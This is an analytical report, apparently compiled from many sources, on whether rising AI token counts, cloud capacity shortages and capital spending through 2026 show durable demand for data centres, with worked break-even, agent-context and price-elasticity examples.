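# Token usage, compute shortages and capital spending as evidence of durable demand for AI infrastructure

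## What durable demand for AI infrastructure would mean

AI infrastructure consists of the data centres, chips and power supply used to run artificial intelligence models. A small group of companies spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year building it. Fortune (2026) put this investment at roughly 2% of GDP a year and traced it to a single premise about the demand for computing. Some firms, such as CoreWeave, finance data centres before they have tenants. The research group Epoch AI observed in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that whether this is a bubble depends largely on whether there will be enough demand for the finished data centres.

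Demand for AI infrastructure is durable if customers are willing to pay for computing capacity for long enough, and at high enough prices, to cover the full cost of the equipment over its life. It is speculative if purchases rest on expected future gains or outside funding rather than the value of present use. The companies involved say durable demand is already visible in rising use, sold-out capacity and growing budgets. Their critics answer that much of the current demand depends on cheap subscriptions and investors' money.

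### From the user to the chip maker

A language model reads and writes in tokens, fragments of text that in English average about three quarters of a word. Models also turn images and sound into tokens. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, while the process that produces the model is called training. Both take place on accelerators, chips built for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Few users of AI own accelerators, so most rely, usually through one or two intermediaries, on a cloud host, a company that rents out computing capacity. The largest hosts are Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, and CoreWeave is one of those that specialize in AI computing.

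*Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), divides the industry into five layers, from bottom to top: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. Money enters mostly at the top. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, a summary of a mid-2026 study by the research firm Exponential View, traces $100 spent by a customer of the coding tool Cursor. About $60 goes to the laboratory that supplies the model, typically OpenAI or Anthropic. The laboratory pays about $30 of that to a cloud host, which must use it to pay for accelerators, buildings and electricity.

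Adding up what each company receives would give $190 of "AI revenue" from $100 of customers' money. Analysts therefore have to subtract the overlaps, and sometimes they have to guess how large they are. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* subtracts $11 billion for Microsoft's resale of OpenAI's models and another $7 billion for the overlap between Anthropic and the clouds of Amazon and Google. The second figure is an assumption, because the vendors do not disclose it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also all invested in laboratories that rent computing from them, so their revenue can include some of the money they invested.

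Du (2026) points out in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that buyers cannot store or resell tokens, because the model produces them at the moment of use. An additional token costs little to produce until the hardware is full, after which output cannot increase. Because buyers cannot stockpile tokens against a future shortage, token figures are free of one common source of false demand, whereas customers can reserve accelerators and leave them idle.

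### The inference from use to returns

The case for building runs in four steps:

1. Token volumes are rising, so use of AI is growing.
2. Cloud hosts are short of capacity, so buyers want more computing than exists.
3. The hosts plan to spend more, so well-informed firms expect the demand to last.
4. New data centres will therefore earn back their cost.

Recent figures fit the premises. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that traffic through Google's programming interface, which other companies' software uses to call its models, reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, up 40% in three months. Amazon told investors in July that it would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon had raised its planned capital expenditure for the year from $200 billion to $220 billion.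 Amazon attributed the increase to the higher cost of memory chips, so the bigger budget does not necessarily mean more computing capacity.

In an April 2026 shareholder letter, summarised on Amazon's website, chief executive Andy Jassy rejected the word "bubble" and said that capacity limits were leaving demand unserved. He wrote that Amazon was not investing "on a hunch", because customers had already committed to a substantial portion of the capacity that the year's spending would create. OpenAI alone had committed more than $100 billion. He conceded that free cash flow suffers while growth is fast, because Amazon pays for land, power and chips between 6 and 24 months before it can bill customers for them. He expects the returns to look attractive a couple of years after the equipment enters service, as they did when Amazon's cloud business first expanded. Such commitments are better evidence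 of durable demand than a forecast, but they depend on the customers' ability to pay.

Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, disputes that ability. IT Brew's *Ed Zitron on AI bubbles, government subsidies, and more* describes him as one of the more prominent voices warning of a collapse. In *The AI Demand Bubble*, he collects bank analysts' estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic supply more than 70% of the AI revenue of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. For Amazon in 2026, he cites an estimate of 73% from Barclays and a second estimate of 59%. By his count, the three companies have put a combined $77 billion into the two laboratories, neither of which could pay its bills without new money from investors. He concludes that there is "not really that much demand for AI". A companion piece in his newsletter, *Don't Look Up*, argues that the capacity under construction would have to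 earn at least $360 billion a year, and finds hardly any other customers large enough to provide that revenue.

The conclusion goes further than the figures support. A laboratory resells the computing it rents, so it would count as one customer for its host even if a hundred million people paid for its models. Demand for the models can therefore be broad even when the hosts have few customers. The figures do show that the hosts' returns depend on whether two companies can collect enough from their own users to cover the computing they rent.

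Other measures make the two laboratories look smaller. Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the leading developers did not use most of the world's AI computing in May 2026, but warned that OpenAI and Anthropic might raise their share quickly. In an October interview, recounted by 砺石 (2026) in *最新深度访谈，黄仁勋透露了哪些关键信息？*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the leading laboratories at 25% to 30% of computing demand. He said about a third comes from scientific and conventional computing, and about another third from start-ups and newer cloud hosts. Huang is not a neutral source, since he sells the chips, but his figure does not contradict Zitron's, which is a share of three companies' AI revenue rather than of Nvidia's market. His interviewer, the investor Brad Gerstner, estimated the revenue of the laboratories and some related companies at about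 $200 billion for 2026, and thought it would have to double in 2027 and again in 2028 to justify the capital spending.

### The break-even condition

Whether a data centre earns its cost is in the end a matter of arithmetic. Over the life of an accelerator, its owner breaks even when

average hourly rent × utilisation = capital cost per hour + running cost per hour

and makes money when the left side is larger. Utilisation is the share of installed capacity doing work. The formula takes the simple case in which a chip earns only while it works; under a long reservation the host also collects rent for idle hours, at least until the customer has to decide whether to renew.

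A hypothetical accelerator costs $50,000 installed, lasts five years (43,800 hours) and costs $0.50 an hour to run. Excluding interest, the purchase price comes to $1.14 for each hour of its life, so the chip must bring in about $1.64 an hour to break even. Customers use it around the clock in both of the scenarios compared below.

| | Rent holds | Rent halves after year two |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly rent, years 1–2 | $2.20 | $2.20 |
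| Hourly rent, years 3–5 | $2.20 | $1.10 |
| Average over five years | $2.20 | $1.54 |
| Needed to break even | $1.64 | $1.64 |
| Result per accelerator | gain of about $24,500 | loss of about $4,400 |

At the end of the second year, the two owners have identical accounts. Each has taken in about $29,800 after running costs, has a fully occupied machine, and still has about $20,200 of the purchase price to recover. An observer couldn't tell from these records which owner made the good investment. That depends on whether the rent over the remaining three years is above or below about $1.27 an hour.

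Chips can stay heavily used even when the investment in them has failed. The owner whose rental income has halved will keep the machine on, because the $50,000 is already spent and $1.10 an hour still exceeds the running cost of $0.50. The chip goes on serving tokens, perhaps more of them each year as software improves, while its owner loses money on the purchase.

A sixth year at $1.10 would turn the loss into a gain of about $800, which is one reason people argue over how long chips last. Counting interest would raise the required rent in both histories. Rents have already fallen by roughly this much once. Business Engineer reports that one-year contracts for the H100 dropped from $3.05 an hour to $1.70 by mid-2025, before recovering to $2.40.

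### Real use, profitable use and lasting use

When a host says it could sell more capacity than it has, it is reporting demand at its current price. That is only one point on the demand schedule, the quantities buyers would take at every possible price, and it reveals little about the rest. For example, a host with 1,000 of the accelerators described above might receive requests for 1,500 at $1.10 an hour, 850 at $1.64 and 600 at $2.20. At $1.10, it would be sold out, with a third of requests unfilled. But its hourly revenue per installed accelerator would be $1.10 at the lowest price, $1.39 at the middle price and $1.32 at the highest, all below the $1.64 cost. If customers instead requested 1,500 at $2.20, the host would also be sold out, but it would earn $2.20 per accelerator and more than cover that cost.

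The answer therefore depends largely on how strongly buyers respond to price (their price elasticity), which is hard to observe in advance. *Ways to think about token pricing* places the price of a token between the seller's cost of producing one more and the buyer's return from it, and says nobody knows either figure. Digital Today reports that all 12 chief technology and information officers who spoke to Jen Stave of Harvard Business School's AI lab had trouble calculating that return.

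Use can also be real but priced too low for the seller to sustain. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers on flat monthly plans run OpenClaw, a tool for running AI agents for long stretches, and began billing that use by the token. Futurism quotes Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding product, saying that the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". A count of tokens from the weeks before the change would have measured how much people use when an extra token costs them nothing. The return on a data centre depends on how much of that use continues at the metered price.

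Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that data centres take one to two years to build, so a company buying computing capacity must commit billions of dollars to demand "that is not yet proven", and an error of even a few years can be catastrophic. Jassy gives chips and servers a useful life of five to six years. With Amazon's delay of 6 to 24 months before billing, equipment bought in December 2026 has to keep earning into the early 2030s, while a queue of customers in 2026 is evidence about demand at the start of that period.

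Demand can therefore be both real and speculative. *Jevons or Bust*, an essay from the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, comes close to treating the two as opposites. It contrasts "real, present-day actual consumption" with the speculative demand behind dark fibre, the optical cable that telecoms firms laid in the 1990s and left unlit, and argues that if real consumption keeps growing, the size of the build-out is "sort of besides the point". The whole argument depends on the essay's condition that the consumption be enduring. The essay also concedes the counter-example of American shale drilling, where wells produced plenty of cash at first and then steadily less. Many investors lost money even though people were burning the gas.

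Outside funding shows that someone is taking a risk, but it would also be a mistake to conclude that the demand it supports won't last. A laboratory that rents accelerators with investors' money is a speculative buyer by any ordinary definition, but its demand will have proved durable if its own customers later pay enough to cover the rent.

### A test for evidence

An indicator supports durable demand only to the extent that it is more likely to appear if demand is durable than if it is not. Full occupancy in the second year of the worked example provides no support, because it appears in both histories. Observing an indicator multiplies the odds that demand is durable by the ratio of the two likelihoods. If a reported shortage had a 90% chance of appearing under durable demand and a 60% chance otherwise (the numbers are invented), the ratio would be 1.5, and someone who began at even odds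 should raise their probability of durable demand to 60%. The report would therefore provide some support, but much less than the word "shortage" suggests.

Rising token usage, compute shortages and growing capital spending may be weaker evidence together than they appear, because they can share a single cause. Suppose investors put a large sum into an AI laboratory, which uses the money to keep its subscriptions cheap. Token usage rises, so the laboratory rents more accelerators. Cloud providers then run short, order more chips and announce larger budgets. One funding round has produced all three indicators, but a surge of customers paying full price would produce them too. Evidence that could distinguish the two cases includes whether customers stay after a discount ends and whether rental prices for accelerators hold up once new capacity opens.

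## What token counts measure

The case for building more data centres starts from rising token volumes. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), called tokens a "great proxy" for AI adoption, "many representing a problem being solved". An earlier article on the technology news site The Decoder, *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, argued that Google's count mostly reflects computing effort and does not directly show what users do or gain.

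A token count measures work that chips performed. It is evidence of demand only if somebody wanted the work enough to pay for it. The number of tokens used per request has also changed a great deal since 2024.

### Google's two series

Google has the longest public record. It publishes a monthly total "across our surfaces", which covers its own products, such as Search and the Gemini chatbot, and outside developers' use of its models. It also publishes a per-minute rate for its programming interfaces alone, which it calls model APIs. The monthly totals below come from Google (2025), Google's *Gemini Enterprise* and Pichai's speech, which also gives the API rate for May 2026. Rijo collected the other API rates. The last column converts the per-minute rates to totals for a 30-day month.

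| Period | All products (trillion tokens a month) | Model APIs (billion tokens a minute) | Model APIs (trillion tokens a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 9.7 | – | – |
| Spring 2025 | 480 | – | – |
| June 2025 | 980 | – | – |
| Summer 2025 | 1,300 | – | – |
| Third quarter 2025 | – | 7 | 300 |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | – | over 10 | over 430 |
| First quarter 2026 | – | 16 | 690 |
| May 2026 | over 3,200 | 19 | 820 |
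| Second quarter 2026 | – | 22 | 950 |
| Third quarter 2026 | – | nearly 32 | nearly 1,400 |

The total across all products grew about fifty-fold in the year to spring 2025 and about sevenfold the following year. API traffic more than quadrupled in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

The API rate cannot be used to extend the all-products series. Nearly 32 billion tokens a minute is about 1.4 quadrillion a month (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). An analyst who put that number after May's 3.2 quadrillion would conclude that Google's volume had more than halved, when its API traffic had grown by about two thirds. Estimating the total from the API rate is also unreliable. The APIs carried about a quarter of the total in May. If that share was the same in October, the total would have been roughly 5.4 quadrillion, but the share can change whenever Google adds a model to another product.

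Mixed units cause mistakes too. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026) converted 10 billion tokens a minute into 430 trillion and called that an annualised rate, but it is the volume for one month. The annualised rate is more than 5 quadrillion.

The dates in the all-products series are imprecise, which makes growth rates uncertain. Google announced 1.3 quadrillion monthly tokens in October 2025 but had reached that level "this summer". In an earlier post, Tunguz (2025) divided each increase by the time between announcements. He found that Google's monthly additions had dropped from 250 trillion tokens to 107 trillion, and asked whether growth was slowing. The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May's total* dates the previous figure, 980 trillion, to June. If Google reached 1.3 quadrillion in August, it was adding 160 trillion a month. If it did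 so in July, it was adding 320 trillion and had not slowed.

The same gap affects a more recent estimate. In *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (2026), a study from Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science, Satoshi Matsuoka treats the rise from 1.3 to 3.2 quadrillion tokens as seven months' growth, which gives annual growth of 4.7 times. Counting from August instead gives about 3.3 times.

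### Other companies and outside estimates

Microsoft reported in April 2025 that it had processed more than 100 trillion tokens in a quarter, five times as many as a year earlier, with 50 trillion in the final month alone. The AI newsletter Interconnects (2025) compared that month's total with Google's 480 trillion and concluded that Google was processing almost ten times as much. But the Microsoft statement quoted in *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?* (Tunguz, 2025) covers "just the number of tokens served by Foundry APIs". Foundry is Microsoft's service for companies that build software on AI models. The newsletter therefore compared Microsoft's Foundry API usage with usage across Google's entire product range. According to Matsuoka, Foundry customers' volume grew by roughly 30% in the first quarter of 2026, a pace that would nearly triple it in a year.

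Little public data exists on OpenAI's token usage. Interconnects cites a February 2024 post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's models generated about 100 billion words a day, or some 4 trillion tokens a month. This figure excludes the text that users and programs sent to the models.

Estimates for China come from third-party trackers. Matsuoka cites a rise from about 30 trillion tokens a day in mid-2025 to nearly 180 trillion in February 2026. The February figure is about 5.4 quadrillion a month, well above what Google reported worldwide three months later.

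The best-documented independent series comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to many developers' models and publishes the volume for each. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reconstructs its weekly history from 437 pages saved by the Internet Archive and, for the last 22 weeks, from OpenRouter's own data feed. Volume rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, about half of Google's API traffic at that time.

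Much of the early growth reflects how small the marketplace was in 2024. The later stages are more informative. Matsuoka puts OpenRouter's volume at about 5 trillion tokens a week in spring 2025 and just over 31 trillion in late May 2026, so volume then grew about fivefold in five months. Nearly all of that fivefold growth falls in the weeks for which Zhang and colleagues used the data feed. They checked their reconstruction against the feed, so the change of source probably does not explain the growth.

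OpenRouter's customers are mostly application developers who want to be able to switch models. Its data excludes large enterprises with negotiated contracts and the model developers' own consumer products, such as chatbots.

### What a count mixes together

A model's input tokens are the text it receives, and its output tokens are the text it generates. Output usually costs more to produce because, as Matsuoka explains, the chip must read the model's active weights and the stored context from memory for each new token, whereas it can process many input tokens at once. If a request repeats text that the host has just processed, the host can reuse the stored results, which is called caching. Cached tokens may still count toward the reported volume, although they take much less work and developers sell them at a lower price.

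Output tokens include text that the user may never see. Reasoning models generate intermediate working before they answer, and a short question can produce thousands of tokens of it. The benchmarking organisation Artificial Analysis found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens as its predecessor, which The Decoder offered as one reason Google's token volume doubled in mid-2025. The switch to the new model could have raised volume even if people asked exactly the same questions. However, Interconnects points out that developers often bill for reasoning by the token, so longer reasoning also brings in more revenue.

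Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and each family of models has its own. If a developer adopted a tokenizer that cut the same documents into 20% more tokens, its token count would rise by 20% with no change in use. The rule of three quarters of a word per token applies only to English, which makes comparisons between Chinese and American totals even rougher.

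Video can add far more tokens to a total than text does. Matsuoka puts a ten-second generated clip at 350,000 tokens, equivalent to about 260,000 English words. Interconnects estimated that an early ChatGPT query used between 100 and 1,000 tokens, so one clip adds as much as roughly 350 to 3,500 such queries. Google's all-products figure includes every kind of media, and The Decoder notes that Google does not break out video, images or audio.

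Finally, a token count gives the same weight to tokens from very different models. By Matsuoka's figures, a million output tokens on OpenRouter in late May 2026 cost $25 to $30 from Anthropic's most capable models and $0.09 to $0.18 from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap Chinese model. A trillion output tokens would have brought in at least $25 million from the Anthropic models and no more than $180,000 from the DeepSeek model. Anthropic had about 11% of the marketplace's tokens and 42% of its revenue, so its tokens earned roughly six times as much on average as other companies' tokens.

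This makes it hard to estimate what a customer paid from the number of tokens it used. After Google announced that about 150 customers had each used around a trillion tokens in a year, The Decoder's *Google leans on token metrics, not revenue* estimated what they had paid. Each customer would have paid $15 million if every token had been output billed at Google's highest price. With a more realistic mix of input, output, caching and cheaper models, the estimate fell to between $2.5 million and $4.5 million.

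When promoting Gemini 3.5 Flash, Pichai said that top companies were processing about a trillion tokens a day and would save more than $1 billion a year by moving 80% of their work to it from other leading models. Their spending could fall by that much without any change in their token count.

### Repeated context in agents

An AI agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly to complete a task, for example by reading files, editing code and running tests. The model keeps no memory between calls, so in the simplest design the agent sends the whole history with each call.

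Suppose an agent makes 20 calls. The first contains 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each later call adds 2,000 tokens of new results. The inputs are then 10,000 tokens, 12,000, 14,000 and so on up to 48,000. In general, with *n* calls, a starting context of *C* tokens and *d* new tokens per call,

total input = *nC* + *d* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

which here gives 200,000 + 380,000 = 580,000 tokens. Only 48,000 of them are distinct. The other 532,000, or 92%, are text that the model has already processed at least once.

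The second term grows with the square of the number of calls, so small changes in how an agent works have large effects on token volume.

| Agent's design | Total input tokens | Distinct tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 calls, full history | 190,000 | 28,000 |
| 20 calls, full history | 580,000 | 48,000 |
| 40 calls, full history | 1,960,000 | 88,000 |
| 20 calls, history cut to the latest 20,000 tokens | 370,000 | 48,000 |

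An agent that struggles and needs 40 calls uses more than three times as many tokens as one that finishes in 20. Trimming the history cuts token volume by over a third without reducing the number of calls. If the host caches repeated text and charges a tenth of the normal price for it, the 20-call task costs as much as about 101,000 uncached tokens, so the raw count overstates the input bill almost sixfold.

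The model needs the history to continue, and processing it uses hardware, so the repetition isn't necessarily waste. But better engineering can remove repetition more easily than any other part of the token volume.

Agents now account for much of the traffic on OpenRouter. Zhang and colleagues report that programming makes up half of the tokens that the marketplace classifies by use. Matsuoka says that agents' traffic overtook people's around 1 February 2026, and that an agent's request uses roughly fifteen times as many tokens as a person's. At that ratio, if agents' share of requests rose from 5% to 20% and the total number of requests stayed the same, token volume would more than double.

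### How much of the growth is demand

Matsuoka puts the growth of the published series at four to seven times a year and argues that the underlying growth in demand is more likely two to three times. He gives five reasons for thinking that the headline numbers run high:

- Companies push AI features onto users who did not ask for them.
- Customers who move their existing work to OpenRouter add to its volume but not to the market's.
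- Sellers, particularly in China's price war, offer tokens below cost.
- Agents process the same context repeatedly.
- Companies publish token figures when the figures are spectacular, and the growth rates of mid-2026 extrapolate from the steepest months of the spread of agents.

Matsuoka does not estimate the size of each effect and add them up, so the lower range is a judgement. A bias that inflates token counts also inflates their growth rate only if the bias itself increases. For example, suppose that 80% of tokens reflected real demand at the start of a year in which total volume grew sixfold. If real demand grew only 2.5-fold, that share must have dropped to 33% by the end of the year. Matsuoka's correction therefore requires that a large share of tokens do not reflect real demand, and that this share has risen rapidly.

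A rough check suggests that tokens users didn't ask for make up a large part of Google's volume but didn't drive its growth. AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above search results, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026, most of whom presumably came to search the web. The APIs carried about a quarter of Google's tokens that month, so at most three quarters can have been unrequested. The true share must be smaller, because the remainder also includes tokens from people who opened the Gemini app on purpose. API traffic grew 2.7 times between the third quarter of 2025 and May 2026, while Google's total grew about 2.5 times over a somewhat longer period.

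Google's engineers also use tokens that no customer bought. Pichai said their internal AI tools processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than three trillion a day in May. Tunguz believes the company's total combines internal and external use. If so, the engineers' use accounts for only about 3% of that total.

Whether migration from elsewhere helps explain OpenRouter's growth depends on the period. Zhang and colleagues found that the marketplace's volume had grown no faster than Google's all-products total, which is hard to reconcile with large numbers of customers moving to OpenRouter. Similarly, in the year to May 2026, volume grew about sixfold at OpenRouter and sevenfold at Google. Since May, however, OpenRouter has grown about fivefold, while Google's API traffic has risen by two thirds. Migration may well account for some of that difference.

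The fifteenfold gap between agents' and people's requests is based on OpenRouter's traffic, but Matsuoka's description of the extra tokens as "substantially redundant" is his own assessment. The worked example makes that assessment plausible for an agent that resends its full history, though an agent that trims its context would repeat much less.

There is less evidence about subsidy than about the other biases in token counts. Nobody has published an estimate of how many fewer tokens buyers would use if prices covered costs, and Anthropic's withdrawal of flat-rate access for OpenClaw shows only that some heavy use had been underpriced. Companies that rank their staff by token use can also inflate token counts, because the ranking gives staff a reason to waste tokens.

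Later figures allow a partial test for selective disclosure. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has now reported its API token rate for five consecutive quarters. The rate grew about 60% in the first quarter of 2026, when agents were spreading fastest, then 38% and 40% in the next two quarters. That fits Matsuoka's suspicion that growth in early 2026 was unusually steep, but growth of 40% a quarter would still nearly quadruple the rate in a year.

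In July 2026, Matsuoka thought that even two to three times might prove too high. He said businesses had spent 2025 putting as much context as possible into every request, then began in the second quarter of 2026 to ration budgets, prune context and send work to cheaper models. He proposed treating his estimate as an upper bound until two more quarters of data were available. The data so far, from Google and OpenRouter, show no sign that savings on each task have outweighed growth in the number and length of tasks. But they are raw counts with the same biases, so they don't establish how fast underlying demand is growing.

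The strongest reason to think that much of the growth is real is that revenue has risen too. Revenue excludes summaries that nobody bought and counts cached tokens only at their discounted price. Zhang and colleagues calculate that revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over the first year of a typical leading model's life, faster than the combined revenue of the largest AI developers. Interconnects had already argued in 2025 that usage was growing across the industry and that much of it was profitable, citing an analyst's estimate that gross margins on API sales sometimes reached 75% or more.

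The number of large customers has also increased. In May 2026, Google counted more than 375 cloud customers that had each processed over a trillion tokens in the previous year, up from the 150 it had announced earlier. By July, the count was nearly 500. But the threshold is fixed, so it gets easier to cross as agents use more tokens per task.

Revenue has generally grown more slowly than token usage. Google's cloud revenue rose 82% in the year to the second quarter of 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). That figure covers many services besides AI models, but it is far below the fourfold rise in API traffic over roughly the same period. Falling costs explain some of the gap. Tunguz quotes Google as saying it had cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78%, which would let it process about 4.5 times as many tokens for the same money. A company with savings that large could report a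 fourfold increase in tokens without more data centres. Some of the revenue may also come from investors' money.

### What the counts leave out

Token counts can also understate the use of AI. Many developers release open-weight models, which anyone can run on their own machines without a cloud company counting the tokens. Google's open Gemma models had passed 900 million downloads by July 2026, though downloads do not show how much a model is used. Matsuoka expects private use to grow as companies try to keep confidential data in-house, especially outside the United States, where many businesses distrust American providers. Such use would be demand for AI, but it would not fill the data centres that cloud hosts are building.

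Better models can lower the token count while doing more for the user. In the example above, a model that solved the problem in 10 calls instead of 20 would process 190,000 input tokens, a third of the original number, and the customer would get the same result sooner. Token counts also understate how many people a feature reaches when it shows the same answer to many users. Interconnects suspects that Google does this with some search summaries, generating them once and showing them to thousands of people.

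Providers also hold volumes down by limiting access. Rijo reports that from 9 October 2026 free Gemini accounts lost the Flash and Pro models and kept only Flash-Lite. Google gave no reason, but it had told investors in July that it was still "supply constrained". A supply-constrained company can report only the tokens it serves. When it opens a new data centre, its volume may jump because it can serve requests it had been turning away, even if demand has not grown.

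## How token use responds to price

Token volume and spending can move in opposite directions. *全球AI大模型周调用量回落6.75%，TOP 5中国占四席* (温, 2026) reports that token use on OpenRouter fell by almost 7% in the week to 6 December 2026. Use of Hy4 Flash, a cheap model from the Chinese company Tencent, fell by about 16 trillion tokens, while use of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rose by 2.6 trillion. Tencent charges 0.5 yuan, about seven US cents, for a million input tokens, according to *是美国的11.9倍！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%* (宋, 2026), published two weeks after the model's release. Tunguz lists an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, at $5 for the same amount. If Opus 5.5 is priced about the same, the added Claude tokens cost roughly twelve times as much as the lost Hy4 tokens would have, so buyers may well have spent more that week even though they used fewer tokens.

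Data centres earn back their cost from spending, which is price times quantity. How spending changes after a price cut depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent and nothing else changes. If the elasticity is *ε* at every price, and the price changes by a factor *r*, then

new quantity = old quantity × *r*^(−*ε*)

new spending = old spending × *r*^(1−*ε*)

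The table applies these formulas to a price that halves.

| Elasticity | Change in tokens | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% |
| 1.0 | +100% | none |
| 1.5 | +183% | +41% |

Token volume grows in every row, but spending grows only when the elasticity exceeds one.

### The Jevons effect

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because people would find so many new uses for cheaper steam power. Investors in AI infrastructure make the same argument about computing. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) states that in a competitive market, greater efficiency increases resource use only if the elasticity of demand is greater than one. This is because the price of a token equals the cost of the resources that produce it, so total spending equals the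 total cost of those resources.

Prices do not always follow costs so closely. Suppose that better software halves the chip time per token, the seller cuts its price by 30%, and the elasticity is 1.2. Customers then buy 53% more tokens and spend 7% more, but producing those tokens takes 23% fewer chip hours than before.

When a seller cuts its price by accepting a thinner margin, each token still takes as much chip time as before, so any increase in use adds to the demand for chips, even if the elasticity is far below one. Du thinks competition that narrows margins has driven much of the fall in prices since May 2024. In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek priced its R1 reasoning model at $0.55 per million input tokens, 96% below OpenAI's o1, and Du infers that o1's high price had reflected market power more than cost. R1 may also have been cheaper to run, in which case only part of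 the gap was margin.

### The November 2026 figures

The news site EconoTimes reported a striking divergence between volume and spending in late 2026. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) put the rise in paid tokens from October at 79% and the fall in the average price, weighted by volume, at 39%. Multiplying the two gives

1.79 × 0.61 = 1.09

or a 9% rise in spending. The site reported 8%, and rounding can account for the difference. Spending had grown by 40% in October, so its growth slowed sharply in a month when token volume nearly doubled.

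EconoTimes does not name the index behind these numbers, and it published them on 26 November, before the month was over. OpenRouter is the most likely source. The article mentions higher use of Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, which together accounted for about half of OpenRouter's tokens in the last full week of November, according to 宋's figures. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), published two days later, attributes similar statistics to OpenRouter. It reports that paid tokens rose 39% in the latest four-week comparison, to the week of 16 November, while spending was flat. Different dates could explain why the two articles' figures don't match, since Tencent released Hy4 Flash only on 16 November, but it is unconfirmed that the earlier figures came from OpenRouter.

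If the index comes from OpenRouter, it covers a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimated that OpenRouter handled just under 1% of all inference. An index of paid tokens also leaves out free models, including an Nvidia model that was among OpenRouter's ten most used in early December.

Over a longer period, between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026, paid tokens on OpenRouter rose 44-fold, the average price fell by 83%, and spending rose 7.6-fold. The fall in price offset much of the growth in volume, but spending still grew rapidly, although some of the increase may have come from customers who had previously bought elsewhere.

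### Why the ratio is not an elasticity

The ratio of logarithmic changes for November's 79% rise in token use and 39% fall in price is 1.2. Dividing the percentages gives about two, but this is less accurate for changes this large. When price falls, the logarithmic ratio exceeds one whenever spending rises, so a ratio above one shows only that spending grew. The ratio would equal the elasticity only if nothing except price had affected demand.

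New models and new uses increase demand even at constant prices. The next table shows the elasticity that November's figures would imply at different rates of this underlying growth.

| Growth in tokens if prices had not changed | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.18 |
| 10% | 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.81 |
| 40% | 0.50 |

Underlying growth above about 9% in the month would put the elasticity below one. Growth of that size is easy to believe, given that spending had grown by 40% in October.

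The average price can also fall without any seller cutting a price. Suppose a marketplace sells 100 trillion tokens at an average of $0.50 per million, for $50 million. New customers then buy 79 trillion tokens of a cheap model at $0.06 per million. Volume rises by 79%, the average price falls by 39%, and spending rises by 9%, just as in November, even though existing customers buy the same tokens at the same prices as before.

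Most of the 39% fall in the average price probably came from a shift toward cheaper models. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) recorded the list prices of 374 paid models every day of the month. Of these prices, 83% never changed, and the others had 129 cuts and 123 increases, a balance unlikely to have lowered the average so much. The shift had been under way for months. In June, the research firm Sacra reported in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) that OpenRouter's own revenue per token had dropped by about 60% as Chinese open models grew from roughly 2% of its volume to more than half.

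Agents produce the same pattern through caching, which can cut the cost of input tokens by about 90% with no change in list prices, according to the market data company YipitData. At that discount, input tokens for the 20-call agent in the previous section's example would cost about 17% of the list price on average. A customer who replaces single requests with such an agent buys many more tokens at a much lower average price, which would look like a strong response to a price cut on a chart.

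a16z's essay on the Jevons effect used YipitData's analysis of OpenRouter to show the price per token falling to about a third of its February 2025 level while volume rose fivefold. The essay's answer to whether lower prices had caused the growth was "seems like it, but it's a little hard to tell". Demirer and colleagues also used OpenRouter data for 2025 but found average prices fairly stable. Their data did not include caching discounts, which may be why the results differ.

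EconoTimes also published a "price elasticity measure" for OpenRouter, which fell from 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.2 in the fourth. An elasticity of 5.5 would mean that a 10% price cut raises use by 78%. Buyers' sensitivity to price is unlikely to have been that high and then fallen so far within two quarters. More likely, the spread of agents and cheap models in the spring raised volume for other reasons and inflated the ratio.

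### How fast prices are falling

Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper depend on what they hold constant. Zhang and colleagues calculated several price indexes from the same OpenRouter records for February 2024 to October 2026. One is a hedonic index, which estimates how the price would have changed if models' capability, speed and other features had stayed the same.

| Measure | Change per year |
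|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: each model compared with itself, weighted by use | +11% |
| Zhang and colleagues: each model compared with itself, unweighted | −14% |
| Zhang and colleagues: average price paid | −17% |
| Du: mid-priced models | −36% |
| Du: cheapest tier of models | −47% |
| Zhang and colleagues: hedonic index | −71% |
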